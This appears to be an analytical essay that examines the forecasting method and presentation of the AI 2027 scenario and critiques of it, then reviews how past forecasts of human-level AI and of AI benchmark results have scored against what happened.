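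| Length of task at the start | Length required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, the superhuman coder arrives just eight months later if the starting AI can only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, which means it can do effectively nothing. One reader reran the full simulation from that starting point, and the distribution of arrival dates still peaked in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

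The authors had reasons for expecting some acceleration. Lifland told AXRP that AI will presumably one day be better than people at tasks of every length, so the measure has to reach infinity, and to do that it must at some point grow faster than a steady exponential. He also thinks that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, whereas going from a hundred-year project to a 500-year one takes few. Titotal doubted the second claim because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. The first claim does not establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

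When Titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI had helped researchers was 3 to 30%. METR's record also had only 11 data points, which many curves could fit. Titotal drew two that fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reached tasks of infinite length and the other reached tasks of a few months. With six different curves and a plausible story for each, he could predict a superhuman coder within a year, in ten years or never.

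Titotal's most serious charge was that the supplement gave a false appearance of rigour. A graph on the website showed AI's past progress lying along the predicted curve, but the model had not produced that curve. Lifland confirmed that he had drawn it separately, with each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%, so that it would reach the superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. When he later checked, the curve was barely within the range of runs that matched the story. Similarly, the supplement fitted a curve to AI's scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. Titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the supplement listed the dates.

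Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They rejected his conclusion that nobody should base decisions on such a model, and asked what people should use instead. Anyone choosing a career or drafting a law has to assume something about when advanced AI will come, and they believed theirs was the best model anyone had published. Titotal answered that people should look for plans that would work under almost any timeline. That is good advice where such plans exist, but a student deciding whether to start a six-year degree may not have one.

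Later events mostly supported the critics on the technical points. The authors first replied that the criticisms would not significantly move their median, then edited the reply to say that they might. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with spotting some of the problems before titotal did. By August 2026 the authors' list of the method's "huge weaknesses" included the disagreement over acceleration and the difficulty of saying how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to complete.

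The model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland published 2030 as his own median because, as AI Futures Project explains, he thought the model might be mistaken or might leave something out. A forecaster with a new and untested model ought to allow for unknown errors in this way, but someone who looked only at the graph would not have known that Lifland had done so.

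### The dispute over the title

Some criticism concerned the name rather than the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the title misled people. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to be at least as dangerous as the authors do, wrote that the title sacrificed credibility "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", and that more cooperative people would suffer for it when 2027 came. Another critic asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why authors with medians of 2028 and 2031 had not chosen 2029 or 2030, and called using a modal year "a bit disingenuous".

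Lifland replied that he saw nothing wrong with using the modal year as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. That is a sensible test for the setting of a story. The test for a title should be stricter, because most people who see the title never read the story and so miss the disclosure.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out that experts might also have a duty to warn people about an early date even if it is less than 50% likely. This is the best argument for setting the story in 2027. But the title "AI 2027" looks like a prediction, and a warning needs to be clearly worded as one, such as "AI could do this as early as 2027".

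The authors had held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like". His third choice was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", with the proposed web address superintelligence2027.com, and he now thinks that only this one would have been an improvement. He told Yudkowsky that the team would probably have changed the title if he had complained before publication. Others defended it, arguing that a duller name would have drawn less attention. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to people focusing on the date more than the team had expected, but that many of them had moved in the right direction, towards thinking that advanced AI could come quickly.

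### Revisions and grades

AI Futures Project also gives a history of the two forecasters' medians for AGI, some of them reconstructed from old comments.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
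| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

For most of the period, these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, although press coverage might give the impression that they keep predicting AGI too early and then postponing it. Lifland moved his median earlier at every recorded revision between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was adjusting too slowly to the evidence. He says he started from the assumption that people who work on AI risk are biased towards early dates, and then badly underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and general-knowledge tests.

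The scenario's supporters say that detail makes a forecast easy to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "sticking our necks out" would let people work out years later who had been right. Kokotajlo also uses the scenario to update his forecast, by estimating how fast the world is moving through the events it describes. When he and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 they put it at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures used, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. If the whole scenario runs at that pace from April 2025, its milestones move as follows.

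| Milestone | In the story | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2028 | June 2029 |

The grades are good for such a specific forecast, but the authors assigned them and also chose which predictions to count. In August they dropped some older predictions and left out one about Chinese computing power because they had too little data. They judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very close to what happened. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and they doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security in the story. Their biggest error was to expect AI to become much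 more prominent in an opinion survey than it did.

The grades so far also cover the easier part of the forecast. AI 2027 says that its forecast up to 2026 mostly extends straight lines on graphs, whereas the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. A forecaster could be right about every trend up to the end of 2026 and wrong about what follows. Stretching the later dates by the same factor assumes that the forecast will be about as accurate for the later events as for the earlier trends.

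In the August update the authors largely replaced task length with a new measure, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Their target was now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. In the simple version of the method,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

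Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they give a wait of about 21 months, until roughly May 2028. The wait depends heavily on the guess about today. The average speed-up of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey would cut it to 13 months, while Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a study by METR, would lengthen it to 44.

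He obtained similar dates by extending trends in task length and company revenue, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. But it is weak evidence, because he supplied the key guesses for all three methods. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while making their guesses. Their colleague Brendan Halstead instead became less confident, lowering his estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60% to allow for what the model might be missing.

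Overall, the authors' forecasts became slightly earlier in August. They also announced that from then on they would forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had already been assuming it. The change makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to check. If governments have intervened by 2035 and AGI has not arrived, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

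### The forecast and its presentation

The evidence so far does not show that the forecast was overconfident. Both medians were later than 2027, so if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of that year, its absence will be only weak evidence against them. Suppose that in April 2025 Kokotajlo had given AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then and a sceptic had given it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, an observer who was undecided between them should favour the sceptic by about 1.6 to 1 (95 to 60). Kokotajlo's later range could still be too narrow or centred too early, but this won't be clear until the 2030s.

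The timelines model is easier to fault because it held fixed two inputs that nobody knew well, the starting length and the rate of acceleration. Leaving out uncertainty in a model's inputs makes its ranges too narrow. Lifland's later median partly made up for this, and the new model lets the rate of acceleration vary.

The presentation was overconfident, mainly because of the title. A footnote qualified it, but people who never opened the page didn't see the footnote. The misleading graph also made the data seem to point to 2027 more clearly than they did. Newspapers then added errors, some of which they could have avoided by reading the label on the model's website. A sentence under the title, such as "2027 is our single most likely year, but our lead author thinks it will probably take longer," would have prevented much of this. The authors published something close to that sentence in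 November 2025, more than seven months after the story.

The title may damage the credibility of people besides the scenario's authors. Ord expects that when 2027 ends, many who heard of the scenario will dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, as having been proved wrong. The chance that 2027 will end without AGI is about 80%, according to the authors' own figures from early 2026.

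## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast whose median year for AGI is in the 2030s, but researchers can check predicted dates that have passed and score forecasts of AI's results on particular tests. The predicted dates for human-level AI that had passed by 2012 were all too early. Recent forecasts of test results have more often been too low.

### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

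Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey. If a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence or a partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

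The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The data gave some support to the old saying that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They found no support for the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

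Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their dates had clustered about as far ahead as those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might contain the same errors. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so no prediction could have succeeded by then and only those with early dates could have failed. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040, for example, would not be among the failures.

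Some early experts were cautious. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that when Michie surveyed experts in 1973, the most common answer was "More than 50 years". Armstrong counts a whole survey as one date, the same as a single bold article. People who volunteer a date may also be unusually optimistic. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports a quick comparison in which surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people.

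The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet column. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An expert who built a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

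| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The samples are small, but people trying to build AGI seem to have expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This could mean that they knew more, or that optimists choose to work on AGI. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this self-selection makes the median prediction about two decades too early.

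The study also cannot show whether any of these people were overconfident. Someone who said "probably between 2000 and 2060" and someone who said "certainly in 2030" would both appear in the data as 2030.

### Milestones that came sooner than forecasters expected

Testing whether forecasters were overconfident requires the probabilities they stated at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these in its 2022 tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI's results in tests and competitions. The table uses figures from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to the results that AI achieved.

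| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance, so they were 97.7% sure that it wouldn't happen, though people would normally call them cautious about AI. A forecaster can be overconfident by leaving too little probability for either fast progress or delay. On these four questions, the superforecasters' figures give an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' figures 0.58, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

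These results suggest that the superforecasters' medians were too low and their ranges too narrow. If a group gives less than a 10% chance to a result at least as good as the one that occurred, the outcome lies above its 80% range. Assuming the percentages measure that chance, the outcome was above the superforecasters' implied range in three of the four cases and above the experts' in one.

The four questions are a small sample, and they were closely related, since unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably affected all four. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. If instead AI good enough to win the gold medal was certain to achieve the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, which is about 1 in 43 on the superforecasters'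 figures and 1 in 12 on the experts'. Even then, the results favour the experts' view of AI by nearly 4 to 1.

Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the experts' higher forecasts for AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

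Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. The median of many people's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

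### A panel overtaken by events

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

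That was a large miss, but a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts' median amounts to about two. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The record counts only the best of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. The experts may therefore have misjudged AI's programming ability by less than the scores suggest, though they were asked to forecast the score.

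In spring 2026 the institute asked about METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, this time at 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts'.

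The experts' answers implied that progress would slow sharply. METR has measured two growth rates for the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability. At the slower rate, a doubling every 196 days, that length would reach about 7 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours around the end of January 2027. The median expert thought that AI had an even chance of managing 8-hour tasks by 2030. A slowdown is possible, but an expert who expects one so soon should have a reason for it.

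Even people who work on these measurements have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 a forecaster who has since joined METR made predictions for the year. The best AI could then complete five-hour tasks about half the time, and the trend pointed to tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. About a month later, the forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the predictions for software "already feel much too conservative". But surprise can also make people decide too quickly that a forecast was wrong. The same forecaster had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and at first thought this had clearly failed. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of ten of the predictions, the forecaster found that the case was more ambiguous.

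This doesn't prove that the panel was overconfident, because outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. Judging overconfidence requires knowing how much probability the experts assigned to higher scores.

### When forecasters stated their ranges

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, is a more direct test. Its organisers asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 and let them add an 80% range to each estimate. The 421 participants mostly found the survey through social media and a newsletter, and they expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

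| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
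| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of all ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that people claimed and far better than the finance chiefs' 36%. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after it first published the results, so the share for that test may be based on the older figure.

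This is encouraging, but more than 900 ranges would normally provide stronger evidence. Everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the survey tested the group on only seven events. Giving a range was also optional, and those who gave one may have been more careful than the rest.

The ranges did worst on revenue. The organisers had supplied an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many participants who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years gave ranges that allowed for too little growth in companies' spending on it.

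Participants also underestimated the chance of some dangers. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Their forecasts were better for computer security and AI's ability to act on its own, where they gave 60% and 65% chances to increases that also happened.

The forecasters had an easier task than those in the 2022 tournament, because they looked only about a year ahead and could see how well the latest models did. They still reacted strongly to single results. While they were still forecasting, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before o3's result and about 10% above the outcome afterwards.

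### Long-range medians and their conditions

Long-range forecasts cannot yet be checked against outcomes, and small differences in the question can change the answer by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and co-authors report a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in their survey a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which was still 69 years later than the median for outperforming people at every task.

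In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that full automation takes longer because businesses must also adopt the machines. That may explain some of the gap, though 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. They add that the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift between the surveys, so dates are comparable only when the questions matched.

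In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. The institute counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the people it replaces. To settle the question, most of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

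The figure of 2050 also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the probabilities that rest on this assumption by 80% roughly gives the overall probabilities.

| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be wrong, because the experts think AGI will probably not have arrived by then. Without the condition, their median is in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median under the same condition was 2047.

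Asking forecasters what a panel will agree on makes it possible to settle forecasts about vague ideas such as AGI, but the answers are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030, and first presented the answers as probabilities. After criticism, it changed the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" progress, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

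A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If they measured variation as variance, as statisticians usually do, a forecast that weights every expert equally should have a spread about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

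### What a changed date can show

In 2016 Open Philanthropy observed that the median forecast for AI had moved about one year later with each year that passed. A consistent forecaster's dates can recede like this, though critics often mock forecasters for it. Somebody who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will have a median 20 years away. If a year passes without AI and they learn nothing else, their median will still be 20 years away.

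A calibrated forecaster's date should, on average, move slightly later while AI has not arrived, because each year without it rules out some of the early dates. The date moves earlier only if good news about progress outweighs this effect, which makes the recent shifts towards earlier dates more striking. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and co-authors suggests that the 2022 respondents had underestimated how fast AI would improve, unless different kinds of people answered in 2023.

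By 2023 the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI had moved earlier, to 2033, and it has changed much less since. In July 2026 the site listed October 2032 for what appears to be the same event. The expected wait had shrunk from about ten years to six, mainly because time had passed.

Revisions can also show whether people with different views are learning from the same evidence. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups in nine months. By contrast, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months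 of argument during the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views. Events may have changed the superforecasters' minds more than the experts' arguments did.

But a revision only shows that a forecast differs from an earlier one, not that it is more accurate. If forecasters move their estimates for AGI from 2060 to 2047 and it arrives in 2070, the revision will have made the forecasts worse. One large change also doesn't prove that the old forecast was overconfident, because a forecaster with a wide range may just have learned something important. Repeated changes in the same direction, like Lifland's between 2021 and April 2025, are stronger evidence of overconfidence.

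Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The signal would be stronger still if these sources were independent, but survey respondents and modellers can read each other's work, so a mistake in one source could spread to the others.

### Why short-range scores may not carry over

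Good short-range forecasters have so far disagreed about the long run, so their record is not yet a reason to trust their long-range dates. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on settled questions and how much risk they saw for humanity by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later.

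One reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil of Mechanize. Much of the difference between their forecast dates comes from disagreement about how closely test results track progress towards AI that can replace human workers. Both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still not know who is right about this.

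The tests may also stop being useful long before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues say that AI often reaches the top of a leading test within two years of the test's release, and may have seen some of the questions in training. In their view, forecasters have too few settled questions to check their calibration, and no independent researcher has properly tested the most influential models of AI progress. They also find that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

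The remaining progress toward AGI may also differ in kind from the progress forecast so far. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress through steady work and money, from insight. Grind, such as making computer chips smaller, is fairly predictable. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows how far away the necessary idea is. A good record on short-range trends is relevant if AGI needs only more of what companies are already doing, but it may be of little use if AGI needs a new idea.

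Direct evidence on forecasts that span decades is rare because researchers have to wait decades to score them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts that experts and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 some also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these questions could not be settled until 2022.

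Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even in the short run. Experts can therefore forecast some subjects decades ahead with some skill. Tetlock and colleagues present this as a modest result because their samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had to rush.

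It also transfers poorly to AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects with partly known causes, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A forecaster in 1997 knew what a nuclear weapon was and could list the countries with a nuclear programme. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2050 must predict a technology that nobody has built, in a field where forecasters have misjudged progress even one year ahead.

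Their paper does offer a useful check on any long-range forecast. If an event has the same probability f each year, independently of other years, then over T years its probability is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 2% chance each year has about a 40% chance over 25 years. People who add up the yearly figures get 50%, and those who answer with the average yearly figure get 2%. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks build up. A forecaster who gives AGI a 2% chance each year but a 10% chance by 2050 has made this mistake, and it can be detected before 2050.

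### Planning across several futures

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning for one date. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. As an experiment, they had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do most of the drafting of their report, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

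The advice suits a subject on which long-range forecasts have no track record. But planners still need probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how much to spend on each.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how their answers depend on what governments do. An official who is given only a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a new law would lower that chance. Two forecasts, one with the law and one without, would be more useful, although only one of them could be scored.

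Finally, they recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or doing more than half of AI research. Such triggers let a government respond to progress without relying on anyone's predicted date, but they need rules for judging whether the event has happened, just as forecasts do. Two officials could accept the "more than half of AI research" trigger and still disagree about whether it had been met, because one counted hours of work and the other counted discoveries.
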